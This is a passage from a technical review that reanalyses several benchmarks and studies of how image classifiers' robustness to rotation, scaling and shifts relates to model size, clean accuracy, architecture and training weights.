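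Other measures of robustness give similar results. Verified accuracy correlates at 0.32 with the logarithm of the parameter count and at 0.74 with clean accuracy, and its partial correlation with size is −0.28. The share of clean accuracy that a model keeps under attack correlates at 0.36 with the logarithm of the parameter count.

### Comparisons within a family

The best evidence that size predicts robustness comes from pairs of models with the same design. Attack accuracy rises from 41.2% for ViT-B/16 to 49.2% for ViT-L/16, and from 56.4% for the base BEiT to 65.6% for the large one. The larger model in each pair has about three and a half times as many parameters.

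Higher clean accuracy explains only part of these gains. Across the whole table, attack accuracy rises by about 2.4 points for each extra point of clean accuracy. ViT-L/16 is 2.0 points more accurate than ViT-B/16 on unaltered pictures, so its predicted gain under attack is about 5 points, but its actual gain is 8.0. For BEiT, the predicted gain is a little over 4 points and the actual gain is 9.2. Under attack, the larger ViT also keeps 59% of its clean accuracy, compared with 51% for the smaller one, and the larger BEiT keeps 77%, compared with 67%.

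How far to trust differences of this size depends on the number of test pictures. Nearly all the percentages are multiples of 0.2, which suggests 500 pictures per model, since one picture in 500 is 0.2%. The standard error of an accuracy near 41% on 500 pictures is

$$
\sqrt{\frac{0.41 \times 0.59}{500}} \approx 0.022
$$

or about 2.2 percentage points. If two models had each been tested on a separate set of pictures, the standard error of the difference between them would be about 3.1 points. The ViT gain of 8.0 points is then about two and a half standard errors, and the BEiT gain is three.

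The comparison is more precise if both models saw the same pictures, because a very easy or very hard picture then affects both scores equally and cancels out. Only the pictures on which the models disagree matter. If *b* pictures out of *n* are right only for the larger model and *c* only for the smaller one, the standard error of the difference is

$$
\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b + c - \frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}
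$$

A gain of 8.0 points on 500 pictures means that *b* exceeds *c* by 40. If *b* is 60 and *c* is 20, the standard error is 1.8 points, and the gain is between four and five standard errors. If *b* is 140 and *c* is 100, the models disagree far more often and the standard error is back at 3.1 points. The published table gives only totals, so the actual values of *b* and *c* are unknown. But related models usually fail on many of the same pictures, so the ViT and BEiT gains are unlikely to be due to chance.

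The same table has a larger gain that is not due to parameter count. ViT-B/32 and ViT-B/16 have the same number of layers and 88 and 86 million parameters, but ViT-B/32 has an attack accuracy of 23.4% and ViT-B/16 has 41.2%. The main difference in design is patch size, which gives ViT-B/32 49 patches per picture and ViT-B/16 196. The increase with smaller patches is 17.8 points, more than twice the increase from the base to the large ViT. Much of this again tracks clean accuracy, which is 5.8 points higher with the smaller patches.

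Other models of similar size differ just as much in attack accuracy. ResNet-152 and Mixer both have about 60 million parameters, but ResNet-152 scores 53.8% and Mixer 27.2%. gMLP, the smallest network in the table, scores within half a point of ViT-B/16, which is more than four times its size.

Sampling error also limits what the table can show about adversarial training. The adversarially trained Inception v3 scores 30.6% under attack and the ordinary one 28.2%, a difference of 2.4 points with a standard error of about 2.9 if the samples are treated as independent. Wang and colleagues are right that there is no significant improvement, but with that standard error, the comparison could easily have missed a true benefit of four or five points. The adversarially trained version is also 1.4 points more accurate on unaltered pictures.

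### Depth and width

Only the residual networks allow a test of the claim that depth helps more than width, because ViT-L/16 is both deeper and wider than ViT-B/16. Wide ResNet-50 is the only residual network in the table that differs from a related network mainly in width, so the comparison depends on that one model.

Attack accuracy barely changes with depth from 50 layers upward. It is 54.0% for ResNet-50, 54.2% for ResNet-101 and 53.8% for ResNet-152, even though ResNet-152 has three times as many layers as ResNet-50 and more than twice as many parameters. If ResNet-152 followed the table's overall trend of about 5 points per doubling of parameters, it would score about 6 points higher than ResNet-50.

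Wide ResNet-50 has the highest clean accuracy of any ResNet in the table, but its attack accuracy is 49.4%, 4.6 points below ResNet-50's. This gives some support to half of the claim, that widening helps little, though the gap is only about one and a half standard errors if the samples are treated as separate.

Depth seems to help in just two places. Attack accuracy jumps from 10.6% for ResNet-34 to 54.0% for ResNet-50. Verified accuracy rises from 31.12% for ResNet-50 to 48.2% for ResNet-101, then slips to 46.2% for ResNet-152. Wide ResNet-50 has a verified accuracy of 40.0%, so going from 50 to 101 layers adds 17 points with 19 million extra parameters, while widening adds 9 points with 43 million. This is the clearest pattern in favour of depth, and it depends on the 31.12% figure for ResNet-50 being right.

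There are several reasons to doubt that figure:

- It isn't a whole number of pictures. 31.12% of 500 is 155.6. The only other percentage in the table with this problem is the clean accuracy of gMLP.
- The gap between attack and verified accuracy is 22.9 points, the widest of all eighteen models. For the other four ResNets it ranges from 1.6 to 9.4 points. (Swin, XCiT and PiT also have gaps of 16 points or more, so a wide gap alone proves little.)
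- GeoRobust used an average of 805 queries per picture on ResNet-50, against 1,278 to 1,291 on ResNet-101, ResNet-152 and Wide ResNet-50. Every other model in the table took at least 1,278.
- Those 805 queries took 4.8 seconds, or 6.0 milliseconds each. ResNet-152 took 5.7 milliseconds per query, and it should be much slower than a network with a third of its layers.

The ResNet-50 row may have come from a run with different settings, such as fewer boxes divided per round, though the published figures can't confirm this. The program would then make fewer queries in the same number of rounds, so each round's fixed running time would add more to the average time per query. A less thorough search could also shift both scores in the direction seen here. It would miss some failures, which raises attack accuracy, and leave a larger unexplored box around the worst point, which lowers the estimated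 bound.

Wang and colleagues also tested a ResNet-50 over the same ranges when they compared GeoRobust with grid and random search. That run took 1,295 queries per picture, in line with the other ResNets, and verified 46% of pictures. If 46% is closer to the truth, ResNet-50 is level with ResNet-152 and two points behind ResNet-101, and the gain in verified accuracy from depth disappears. The percentages from that run are all whole numbers, which suggests that it used only about 100 pictures and had a standard error of 5 points. The 15-point difference between the two runs is still nearly three standard errors. The network in the comparison run had a clean accuracy of 74% instead of 78.4%, so it may have had different weights.

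Depth looks more favourable in a comparison that leaves out ResNet-50. ResNet-101 has a third fewer parameters than Wide ResNet-50 but scores 4.8 points higher under attack and 8.2 points higher on verified accuracy. How much of that difference comes from depth depends on how each network was trained.

### Which weights the benchmark used

Each training run produces its own set of weights, so a model library may hold several sets for one architecture. Wang and colleagues loaded their classifiers from version 0.5.4 of TIMM, a widely used public library. Its change notes, reproduced in *(Unofficial) PyTorch Image Models* (2022), show that the library had partly updated its ResNet weights shortly before.

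In October 2021 the library added weights from *ResNet strikes back*, a paper that retrained the standard ResNet-50 with newer optimisation and data augmentation. By November, the weights labelled "a1" were the default for ResNet-50. The *Model card for resnet50.a1_in1k* describes their training recipe, which includes a newer optimiser and a loss that treats each category as a separate yes-or-no question. The training images were the standard 1,000-category ImageNet set.

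The November notes also list new weights for ResNet-101 and ResNet-152, with clean accuracies of 82.0% and 82.8% at 224 pixels. Hugging Face's *Model card for seresnextaa101d_32x8d.ah_in1k* gives the same ResNet-152 accuracy under the label "a1h". According to the notes, another new set of weights, for ResNet-50, would not replace the default. The notes make no such exception for the two deeper networks, so their defaults probably did change. If so, even ResNet-50 and ResNet-101 differ somewhat in training as well as depth.

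The notes list no new weights for ResNet-34. Hugging Face's *Model card for resnet34.a2_in1k* describes a version trained with the newer methods, but those weights are a separate set. The benchmark's ResNet-34 therefore most likely had an older training recipe than the deeper ResNets, and the jump from 10.6% to 54.0% between 34 and 50 layers may be largely due to that difference. In Engstrom and colleagues' tests of ResNet-50, differences in training alone changed results by up to 36 points.

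The benchmark's clean accuracy for ResNet-34, 64.4%, is too low for an older training recipe to fully explain. The older ResNet-34 weights in TIMM score 75.1%, and a ResNet-34 trained with a simple recipe in PyTorch, the framework TIMM runs on, scores 73.3%. The benchmark's ResNet-101, ResNet-152 and gMLP also score below the accuracies in the change notes, but only by 1.6 to 3.4 points, which a slightly harder sample of pictures could produce. ResNet-34's shortfall of nearly 11 points is too large for that. Something else probably went wrong with ResNet-34, perhaps in how the pictures were prepared, and its attack accuracy may be too low for the same reason.

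Wide ResNet-50 seems to have had yet another training recipe. The ResNet-34 model card from Hugging Face lists Wide ResNet-50 weights under the label "racm", which differs from the labels of the three deeper ResNets. If the benchmark used those weights, its only test of width compares networks that were trained differently.

The benchmark's vision transformers (ViTs) may also have been trained on many more pictures than its ResNet-50. In June 2021 TIMM replaced its default ViT weights, where possible, with the best available from AugReg, a project that studied data, augmentation and regularisation for these models. The AugReg release includes classifiers for ImageNet-21k, the larger collection of about 14 million pictures. The change notes don't give the training data behind each default ViT or behind BEiT.

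### BEiT's parameter counts

The benchmark lists 65 million parameters for the base BEiT, while MMPretrain's *Model Zoo Summary*, the catalogue of another model library, gives 86.5 million. Each of the base model's twelve attention layers uses 768 × 2,304 weights to turn the 768 numbers that describe a patch into three new sets of 768, called queries, keys and values. Over all twelve layers, that makes 21.2 million weights. Subtracting them from 86.5 million leaves 65.3 million, so the benchmark's count most likely omits these weights.

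The same omission in the large BEiT, which has 24 layers of 1,024 units, would leave out 75.5 million weights, making the true total about 305 million instead of 230 million. Correcting both counts slightly strengthens the case for size. The correlation between attack accuracy and the logarithm of the parameter count rises from 0.42 to 0.46, with a *p*-value of about 0.05. The partial correlation given clean accuracy moves from −0.33 to −0.29, so clean accuracy remains the better predictor.

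The correction also makes the base BEiT almost exactly the size of ViT-B/16. The two networks have very similar architectures, but BEiT's attack accuracy is 15.2 points higher. That gap is larger than the gain from base to large model in either family, and the base BEiT also beats ViT-L/16 by 7.2 points with less than a third of the parameters. Wang and colleagues attribute BEiT's lead to its pretraining on hidden patches. This is plausible, but the two models may also differ in training data and in how they were fine-tuned for the 1,000 categories.

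## Residual networks and vision transformers under fixed rotations and scalings

Fixed-transformation tests use the same altered images for every network and involve no search. Researchers usually run them on pretrained networks, so the results reflect differences in training as well as architecture, as they do in Wang and colleagues' benchmark.

### Four models on 50,000 photographs

In *Performance degradation of ImageNet trained models by simple image transformations*, Maheshwari (2022) tested two ResNets (a 2015 design) and two vision transformers (a 2020 design) on the full ImageNet validation set. Maheshwari rotated and resized the whole image, including the background. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over clockwise and anticlockwise rotations except at 5 degrees, where the paper reports only one direction.

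| Rotation | ResNet-50 | ResNet-152 | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.1 | 78.3 | 76.6 | 78.1 |
| 5° | 75.5 | 77.8 | 75.9 | 77.7 |
| 10° | 74.5 | 77.0 | 74.4 | 76.6 |
| 25° | 69.4 | 73.2 | 69.1 | 72.7 |
| 45° | 61.0 | 65.8 | 59.8 | 64.7 |
| 90° | 49.9 | 53.4 | 46.6 | 51.6 |

With 50,000 pictures, the standard error of each figure is about 0.2 points, so even a gap of one point is unlikely to come from the choice of pictures.

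The larger model in each family loses less accuracy. ResNet-152 is 2.2 points ahead of ResNet-50 on clean images and 4.7 points ahead at 45 degrees, where it keeps 84% of its clean accuracy and ResNet-50 keeps 80%. ViT-L/16 is 1.5 points ahead of ViT-B/16 on clean images and 4.8 points ahead at 45 degrees. Wang and colleagues' table also shows a gain from the base to the large ViT, but their ResNet-152 did no better under attack than their ResNet-50. Maheshwari's two ResNets match the accuracies that PyTorch reports for its own weights, so their training was probably more alike than that of the ResNets in the benchmark.

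Across the two families, more parameters do not predict greater resistance to rotation. ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16 have nearly the same clean accuracy, as do ResNet-152 and ViT-L/16. In each pair, the ResNet's lead grows with the rotation angle, reaching 3.3 points over ViT-B/16 and 1.8 over ViT-L/16 at 90 degrees, although the transformers have three to five times as many parameters. Clean accuracy predicts the order of the four models at 45 degrees, except that ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16 swap places. ResNet-152 beats ViT-B/16 by 5.9 points despite having fewer parameters.

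A square image rotated by 90 degrees fits its frame exactly, with no empty corners, lost content or interpolation. If Maheshwari rotated the usual square crops, the 25 to 30 points the models lose at 90 degrees must come from the new orientation alone.

For scaling, a factor of 0.5 shrinks the picture to half its width and height within the same frame, and a factor above 1 magnifies it and cuts off the edges. (This is the reverse of λ in the matrix given earlier.)

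| Scale | ResNet-50 | ResNet-152 | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 4.7 | 7.5 | 7.1 | 8.7 |
| 0.3 | 25.1 | 31.3 | 27.3 | 30.4 |
| 0.4 | 45.7 | 52.4 | 46.9 | 49.8 |
| 0.5 | 59.5 | 64.5 | 58.8 | 62.3 |
| 0.6 | 67.5 | 71.4 | 66.7 | 69.3 |
| 0.7 | 72.1 | 75.1 | 71.7 | 73.9 |
| 0.8 | 74.2 | 76.9 | 73.8 | 75.9 |
| 0.9 | 75.5 | 78.0 | 75.7 | 77.7 |
| 1.1 | 75.4 | 77.6 | 76.2 | 78.1 |
| 1.2 | 74.6 | 77.0 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
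| 1.3 | 73.7 | 76.0 | 75.3 | 77.0 |
| 1.4 | 72.7 | 75.0 | 74.5 | 76.5 |
| 1.5 | 71.3 | 74.1 | 73.6 | 75.7 |
| 1.6 | 70.0 | 72.9 | 72.6 | 74.8 |
| 1.75 | 68.1 | 71.3 | 71.3 | 73.4 |

The larger model in each family again does better than the smaller one at every scale, but which family does better depends on the scale. ResNet-152 leads ViT-L/16 by 2.2 points at half size and trails it by the same amount at 1.75 times the original size. ViT-B/16 is ahead of ResNet-50 at scales of 0.4 and below, slightly behind from 0.5 to 0.8, and ahead again from 0.9 upward.

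These losses are much smaller than the 40 points ViT-B/16 lost in Wang and colleagues' worst-case search. In Maheshwari's test, with changes about as large as that search allowed, ViT-B/16 loses about 7.4 points from a 25-degree rotation, 1 point from a shift of a tenth and 0.9 points from scaling to 0.9, which add up to less than 10 points. The two papers may have used different weights, but most of the 40-point loss probably comes from picking the worst combination of changes separately for each picture.

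### Ten classifiers on an enlarged canvas

*Empirical Evaluation of Invariances in Deep Vision Models* (Keremis, Vrochidou and Papakostas, 2025) tested thirty models under blur, noise, rotation and scaling. Ten were ImageNet classifiers, tested on 5,000 validation images, five from each category. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Model | Unaltered | 30° | 90° | 120° | 180° | Resized to 0.25 | Resized to 0.1 |
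|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet-B0 | 78 | 70 | 57 | 43 | 60 | 64 | 30 |
| MobileNetV2 | 73 | 55 | 47 | 32 | 50 | 56 | 22 |
| MobileNetV3-Large | 74 | 68 | 50 | 41 | 54 | 59 | 27 |
| RegNetY-400MF | 68 | 50 | 39 | 26 | 43 | 49 | 13 |
| ResNet-50 | 77 | 64 | 51 | 39 | 52 | 62 | 26 |
| ResNeXt-50 | 73 | 56 | 43 | 31 | 45 | 57 | 16 |
| ConvNeXt-Base | 84 | 81 | 76 | 74 | 72 | 72 | 38 |
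| DeiT-Base | 81 | 79 | 62 | 55 | 65 | 75 | 47 |
| Swin-Base | 82 | 79 | 75 | 76 | 72 | 69 | 36 |
| ViT-B/16 | 81 | 73 | 57 | 46 | 60 | 72 | 43 |

The first six models are convolutional networks with at most about 26 million parameters. The last four have between 86 and 89 million. Of these four, ConvNeXt is also a convolutional network, and the other three are transformers.

As a group, the four large models withstand rotation better than the six small ones, as Wang and colleagues would predict. But they are also more accurate on upright pictures, and their resistance to rotation varies widely. At 120 degrees, Swin-Base scores 76% and ViT-B/16 scores 46%, although they are about the same size and only one point apart on unaltered pictures. EfficientNet-B0, with roughly 5 million parameters, stays within three points of ViT-B/16 at every angle tested. Swin, a transformer, and ConvNeXt, a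 convolutional network, withstand rotation best, so neither type has a general advantage. The difference could come from the architecture or the training recipe, since the ready-made models differ in both.

The scores at intermediate angles reflect shrinking as well as rotation, because Keremis and colleagues enlarged the canvas to keep the whole rotated picture in view. A square picture turned by 30 degrees needs a canvas about 1.37 times as wide, so the object becomes smaller when the software resizes the canvas to fit the network's input. The canvas doesn't grow at 90 or 180 degrees, which may be why ResNet-50 scores 52% at 180 degrees but only 39% at 120 and 40% at 150.

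Test design also affects the results for the other twenty models. The study's ten object detectors, which draw boxes around objects, score between 0.80 and 0.88 before rotation and between 0.64 and 0.66 at 30 degrees. The reference box for a rotated picture is an upright rectangle drawn around the corners of the tilted original box, so it is larger than the object. A detector that draws a tight box is therefore scored lower, which probably explains why the ten scores are so close at 30 degrees.

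The ten segmentation models, which label every pixel, look much steadier under rotation. Keremis and colleagues suggest that labelling pixels may itself encourage this steadiness, but a simpler explanation is that they fine-tuned these models on rotated copies of the training images.

*What DINO saw* (2026) reports a rotation test of DINOv2, a vision transformer trained on unlabelled images. The experimenters rotated each image, extracted DINOv2's features for every patch, rotated the grid of features back to the original orientation, and used a simple classifier to label the regions. If DINOv2 were equivariant to rotation, the classifier's score would not change. The score fell from 0.762 to 0.456 after a 90-degree rotation, but only to 0.760 after a cyclic shift.

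### Turning the object instead of the picture

In *SI-Score*, Yung, Romijnders and colleagues (2021) built a test for cases where only the object tilts, as when a chair falls over, rather than the whole scene, as when someone holds a camera at an angle. They cut 614 objects from 62 ImageNet categories out of photographs and pasted each onto two of 867 uncluttered backgrounds.

The dataset has 611,608 pictures in three parts:

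- **Size:** an upright object in the centre fills between 1% and 100% of the picture, in steps of 1%.
- **Position:** an upright object covering 20% of the picture moves through a grid of 21 × 21 locations.
- **Rotation:** a centred object turns through 18 angles, 20 degrees apart, at each of four sizes.

For position and rotation, Yung and colleagues divided a model's accuracy in each setting by its accuracy in its best setting, so a more accurate model does not automatically score higher.

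Yung and colleagues paired vision transformers with BiT models, a version of ResNet, that had similar clean accuracy and the same pretraining data. Under rotation the differences were small. The ResNet was perhaps slightly better when both were pretrained on standard ImageNet, and the transformer was slightly better when both were pretrained on the larger ImageNet-21k. The transformers did much better with objects near the image's edge. Yung and colleagues suggest that this is because the ResNets' filters treat everything beyond the border as zeros.

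Using group normalisation instead of batch normalisation also made a ResNet-50 steadier when the object moved and slightly steadier when it turned, with the same depth and almost the same number of parameters. Batch normalisation rescales a network's responses using averages over many pictures, while group normalisation uses groups of channels within one picture.

Yung and colleagues also tested CLIP, a model trained to match images with their captions. A standard ResNet-50 beat it by more than ten points on ordinary ImageNet images, yet CLIP was more robust to changes in the object's position and angle. This reverses the pattern in the eighteen-model table, where clean accuracy was the best predictor of robustness. CLIP may differ because it was trained on other data and not fine-tuned on ImageNet. Its ResNet-50 version was more robust to rotation than its ViT-B/32 version.

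Abbas and Deny (2022), in *Progress and limitations of deep networks to recognize objects in unusual poses*, rendered 3D models of objects on background photographs and compared rotating the object alone with rotating the entire picture. Most of the weaker networks did better when the background stayed upright, while the best networks did better when it rotated with the object.

Abbas and Deny suggest that weaker networks rely on upright background features, while a mismatch between object and background disturbs the best ones. Two further tests support this. Turning only the background lowered the weaker networks' accuracy but left the best networks unaffected, and replacing the background with plain grey helped only the best. Rankings from whole-picture tests such as Maheshwari's may therefore not hold when an object is turned but its background is not, as with a fallen chair.

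### Objects seen from unusual angles

In their main test, Abbas and Deny rotated objects out of the image plane, so that a picture might show a truck from below. They rotated each of 17 objects, including a forklift and a park bench, about three axes in two-degree steps, producing 27,540 pictures. They tested 38 networks with 22 million to 645 million parameters.

The networks' accuracy was between 14.5 and 45.5 percentage points lower than on objects within ten degrees of upright, with an average drop of 29.5 points. Most did only slightly better with rotations in the picture plane. For rotations out of the plane, accuracy was lowest around 90 degrees.

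The networks trained only on the standard ImageNet set clustered at low accuracy, though they ranged from 22 to 307 million parameters. Networks trained on more images generally did better. A 480-million-parameter EfficientNet-L2 had the smallest drop in accuracy, 14.5 points. It was trained with Noisy Student, in which one network labels 300 million images and another learns from those labels with heavy augmentation.

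A second network, the 66-million-parameter EfficientNet-B7, was trained with the same method and pictures but did only about as well as many networks pretrained on 14 million pictures. Abbas and Deny conclude that a network must be large enough to benefit from a huge collection of pictures. Because the two networks were trained so similarly, this is fairly good evidence that size matters, but it comes from a single pair that also differs in input resolution.

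Model size and training data together still didn't determine the ranking. The SWAG networks, with up to 645 million parameters and 3.6 billion training images from Instagram, did not beat EfficientNet-L2. SWAG training only cropped and flipped images, while the Noisy Student training used for EfficientNet-L2 also rotated and sheared them.

All these figures are based on 17 objects, so a network that happens to confuse two of them with something else loses many points. More pictures of the same objects don't remedy that. Abbas and Deny also kept only objects that a ResNet-50 recognised more than 90% of the time when upright, which gave that network a high starting accuracy and so more room to drop.

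They then combined rotation about all three axes with shrinking, by moving the object away from the camera until they could barely recognise it. Losses grew to between 24.5 and 78.2 points. For most networks, accuracy on objects that were both rotated and shrunken was close to the product of the accuracies on each transformation alone. For example, a network that is right on 80% of the shrunken objects and 60% of the rotated ones would be right on about 48% of objects that are both. Testing one transformation at a time therefore overestimates accuracy when a camera both tilts and moves away.

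Real footage is easier to classify. Abbas and Deny took about 10,000 frames from videos filmed by people walking around ordinary objects. Average accuracy on these frames was only 5.2 percentage points lower than on conventional photographs of the same ten categories. The drop may be small because people rarely film objects from unusual angles, such as a bench from underneath.

*A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses* (Ollikka, 2024) found that people excel at this task, but do no better than the networks when they see the image only briefly. Vision networks including ViT, Swin, BEiT and ConvNeXt did badly, as did the vision-language models GPT-4 and Claude 3.5. Gemini 1.5 was the exception, with excellent robustness. These were the models of 2024, and their makers have since replaced them.

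Later tests of newer models mostly measure skills other than classification. *Evaluating Foundation Models' 3D Understanding Through Multi-View Correspondence Analysis* (2025) measures how well models segment objects from a new viewpoint. DINOv3 did best, followed by its predecessors DINOv2 and DINO, while SigLIP2, a model trained on pictures and text, did substantially worse. *RotBench* (2025) tests whether multimodal language models can identify how far a picture has been rotated, which is a separate skill from recognising its contents.

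### Smaller objects and blurrier pictures

"Scaling" can also mean either shrinking an object within the frame, as distance does, or lowering the picture's resolution, as a poorer camera does. Lower resolution blurs the object but doesn't change how much of the frame it fills. Maheshwari's shrunken pictures resemble the effect of distance, except that the background shrinks too.

Keremis and colleagues' scaling test measures sensitivity to resolution. They resized each picture by a factor between 0.1 and 3 and passed it to the network. A standard ViT-B/16 needs an input of fixed size, so the software must have resized each picture again to fit. The results fit this reading, because no classifier's accuracy changes by more than about a point between factors of 0.75 and 3.

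The two kinds of scaling affect accuracy very differently. At a factor of 0.1, a typical ImageNet photograph of 500 by 375 pixels shrinks to about 50 by 38, and ResNet-50 classifies 26% of images correctly. Maheshwari's smallest pictures are about 45 pixels across in a 224-pixel frame, and ResNet-50 classifies only 4.7% of them correctly. The model seems to classify blurred objects of normal size much more accurately than sharp but tiny ones.

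Low resolution also reverses the order of the four large models. ConvNeXt and Swin were far ahead under rotation, but at a scaling factor of 0.1, DeiT-Base and ViT-B/16 score 47% and 43%, while ConvNeXt-Base and Swin-Base score 38% and 36%. Even among models of the same size, robustness to one transformation evidently doesn't guarantee robustness to another.

Kirupakaran (2026), in *Image-Scale Robustness and Visual Recognition Performance*, looked for what predicts tolerance of reduced scale in 20 ImageNet classifiers with 3.5 to 88.6 million parameters. Scale here is relative to the reference input resolution, so this too is closer to a resolution test than to a test of distant objects. The measure is a "characteristic scale":

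$$
S_c = \min\{\, s : A(s)/A(1) \ge \tau \,\}
$$

*A*(*s*) is accuracy at scale *s*, and τ is the share of clean accuracy that the network must keep. If τ were 0.9, a network with 80% clean accuracy would need at least 72% accuracy. If its accuracy stayed at or above that level down to a scale of 0.6 and no further, its characteristic scale would be 0.6. A lower characteristic scale means greater tolerance.

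Characteristic scale fell steadily as clean accuracy rose, with a correlation of −0.89. The fitted line predicts a characteristic scale of about 0.74 for a network with 70% clean accuracy and 0.61 for one with 80%. Parameter count alone explained 37% of the variation in characteristic scale between networks, but adding it to clean accuracy raised the explained share only from 79.2% to 79.3%. This matches the eighteen-model table, and in both cases size may still help by making networks more accurate.

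Kirupakaran also lists networks that deviate from the line but interprets the deviations inconsistently. By the paper's definition, a network with a positive deviation needs a larger image than its accuracy predicts, but the paper calls such networks more tolerant. If the definition is right, Swin-T is furthest below the tolerance its accuracy predicts, and MobileNetV2 is furthest above it.

SI-Score changes the object's size and keeps the background the same. A BiT ResNet trained on the standard ImageNet set was slightly better with small objects than ViT-B/16, but a similar pair trained on ImageNet-21k showed no clear difference. Of the two ResNet-50s, the one with group normalisation was more accurate on small objects, while the one with batch normalisation was more accurate on objects that filled at least 40% of the picture.

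Fatima, Jung and Keuper (2025) show in *Corner Cases* how much the background matters in such tests. They cut each object out of its photograph, filled the hole with software, and pasted the object back at a set size, onto either its own background or one from another picture. The table gives accuracy in percent for a standard ResNet-50, a ResNet-50 trained with more data augmentation, and a ViT-Base pretrained with CLIP and fine-tuned on the ImageNet categories.

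| Object's share of the picture, and placement | ResNet-50 | ResNet-50, more augmentation | ViT-Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered photograph | 76.1 | 80.3 | 81.9 |
| 25%, centre, own background | 65.9 | 72.9 | 71.3 |
| 25%, centre, other background | 46.6 | 45.1 | 46.4 |
| 25%, corner, other background | 46.6 | 36.4 | 47.9 |
| 6%, centre, own background | 38.6 | 49.1 | 44.8 |
| 6%, centre, other background | 8.7 | 13.2 | 7.2 |
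| 6%, corner, other background | 7.0 | 4.5 | 5.6 |

When an object fills a quarter of the picture, changing only the background lowers accuracy by 19 to 28 points. Some of the apparent sensitivity to object size is therefore reliance on the background, which takes up more of the picture as the object shrinks.

ViT-Base has more than three times as many parameters as ResNet-50, but the ResNet-50 trained with more augmentation beats it on centred small objects. Whether that augmentation helps depends on the arrangement tested. It adds 10.5 points for the smallest centred objects on their own backgrounds, but takes away 10.2 points for larger objects in the corner of an unfamiliar background.

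### One pixel, and two copies of ResNet-50

Azulay and Weiss (2018), in *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, made changes too small for people to notice. They used 1,000 ImageNet photographs and four protocols:

1. Cut a random square from the photograph, resize it to the network's input size, then cut a second square one pixel further along the diagonal.
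2. Shrink the photograph until its shorter side is 100 pixels, place it at random on a black 224-pixel background, then move it by one pixel.
3. Do the same, but fill the background with colours that continue the photograph.
4. Place the small photograph on black as before, then enlarge it by one pixel without moving it.

They measured consistency by how often the network's top answer changed, so a lower percentage is better. They compared networks from PyTorch and Keras, two software libraries that each distribute their own trained weights:

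| Network | Weights | Cropped, answers changed | On black, answers changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | PyTorch | 6.2% | 18% |
| VGG-16 | Keras | 5% | 11% |
| ResNet-50 | PyTorch | 6.1% | 20% |
| ResNet-50 | Keras | 14% | 29% |
| DenseNet-121 | PyTorch | 6.8% | 19% |

The protocol alone roughly doubles or triples the rate of changed answers. Azulay and Weiss attribute this to unfamiliarity, since small photographs surrounded by black look unlike the training pictures. Answers changed about 10% of the time when the photographs on the black background were close to the networks' expected input size, and about 30% of the time for the more modern networks when the photographs were around 100 pixels. Even among ordinary crops, answers almost never changed for pictures that closely resembled training photographs, while the rate approached 30% for the least typical ones.

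The source of the weights matters about as much. On cropped images, the Keras ResNet-50 changes its prediction more than twice as often as the PyTorch one. The difference of about 8 percentage points is roughly six standard errors for samples of 1,000, so the choice of photographs does not explain it. The two versions have the same architecture and depth, so the likely causes are training and image preparation.

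This affects the comparison between architectures. VGG-16 is much shallower than ResNet-50 and has several times as many parameters. The Keras version of VGG-16 is far steadier than that of ResNet-50, which might suggest that parameters help and depth hurts, but there is almost no difference between the PyTorch versions.

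## Surveys of many pretrained models that take accuracy into account

One unusual set of weights can decide the outcome of a test of four or ten networks. Surveys of a hundred or more average out some of this variation. They also include many networks that differ in size and design but have nearly the same clean accuracy, so a researcher can check whether size or design predicts robustness beyond what accuracy does.

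### How fast the output starts to change

The largest of these surveys covers 410 pretrained classifiers. Gruver, Finzi and colleagues (2022), in *The Lie Derivative for Measuring Learned Equivariance*, calculated how fast a network's output begins to change as the picture begins to turn or move. Mathematicians call this rate a Lie derivative. For a classifier it is

$$
\mathcal{L}f(x) = \lim_{t \to 0} \frac{f(T_t(x)) - f(x)}{t}
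$$

Here *x* is the picture, *T*ₜ transforms it by a small amount *t*, and *f* gives the network's probabilities for the 1,000 categories. (For an inner layer, whose output should turn along with the picture, the formula first turns the output back by *t*.)

Local equivariance error, or LEE, condenses the 1,000 rates into one number:

$$
\mathrm{LEE}(f) = \mathbb{E}_x\!\left[\frac{\lVert \mathcal{L}f(x) \rVert^2}{K}\right]
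$$

The numerator is the sum of the squared rates, *K* is the number of categories, and 𝔼 is the average over many pictures. A classifier whose probabilities did not change with rotation would score zero. Suppose that turning a picture by 0.01 radians, or about 0.6 degrees, lowers the probability of "tabby cat" from 0.90 to 0.88 and raises that of "lynx" from 0.05 to 0.07. The rates are then about −2 and 2 per radian. Their squares add up to 8, and dividing by the 1,000 categories gives an error of 0.008 for this picture.

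Software can calculate the rate with automatic differentiation, which it also uses in training, so there is no need to choose a step size. The measure also captures the effects of shifts smaller than a pixel, which a test with whole-pixel shifts misses.

The 410 classifiers came from TIMM, the library Wang and colleagues also used, and include BEiT, Swin, PiT, XCiT and gMLP networks. They vary widely in size, training recipe and amount of training data.

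Gruver and colleagues report a strong correlation between higher accuracy on test pictures and lower error under shifts. They found no significant difference in this error between convolutional networks, transformers and Mixer-type networks of equal accuracy. This is surprising, because a convolutional layer slides the same filters across the whole picture and so should handle shifts well. The pattern was the same for rotation and for shear, which slants a picture so that a square becomes a parallelogram.

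More accurate networks also had lower errors under hyperbolic rotation, which stretches a picture in one direction while squeezing it in another. But accuracy did not correlate significantly with error under plain stretching. Of these tests, stretching is the closest to the resizing in Wang and colleagues' benchmark, so the survey links accuracy to robustness for rotations and shifts but not clearly for changes of scale.

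Gruver and colleagues also report that larger models tend to have lower errors. However, they do not estimate how much size matters among models of equal accuracy, and they isolate its effect only in a few model families.

The rate at which an output starts to change may be a poor predictor of what happens at 20 degrees. If the rate were zero for every possible picture, the network would be exactly invariant, because a large turn is a series of tiny ones. But the survey measured the rate only on ordinary photographs, and it could be much higher once a picture has turned by ten degrees. Engstrom and colleagues found that the angles at which a network fails often lie in separate ranges, which a measurement at zero degrees can't detect.

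Gruver and colleagues partly addressed this by repeating the survey with two coarser measures. One counted how often the top prediction changed after a shift of 10 pixels, and the other measured the change in output after random shifts of up to 5 pixels. Both showed similar trends, but 10 pixels is less than half of the 22.4 pixels that Wang and colleagues allowed.

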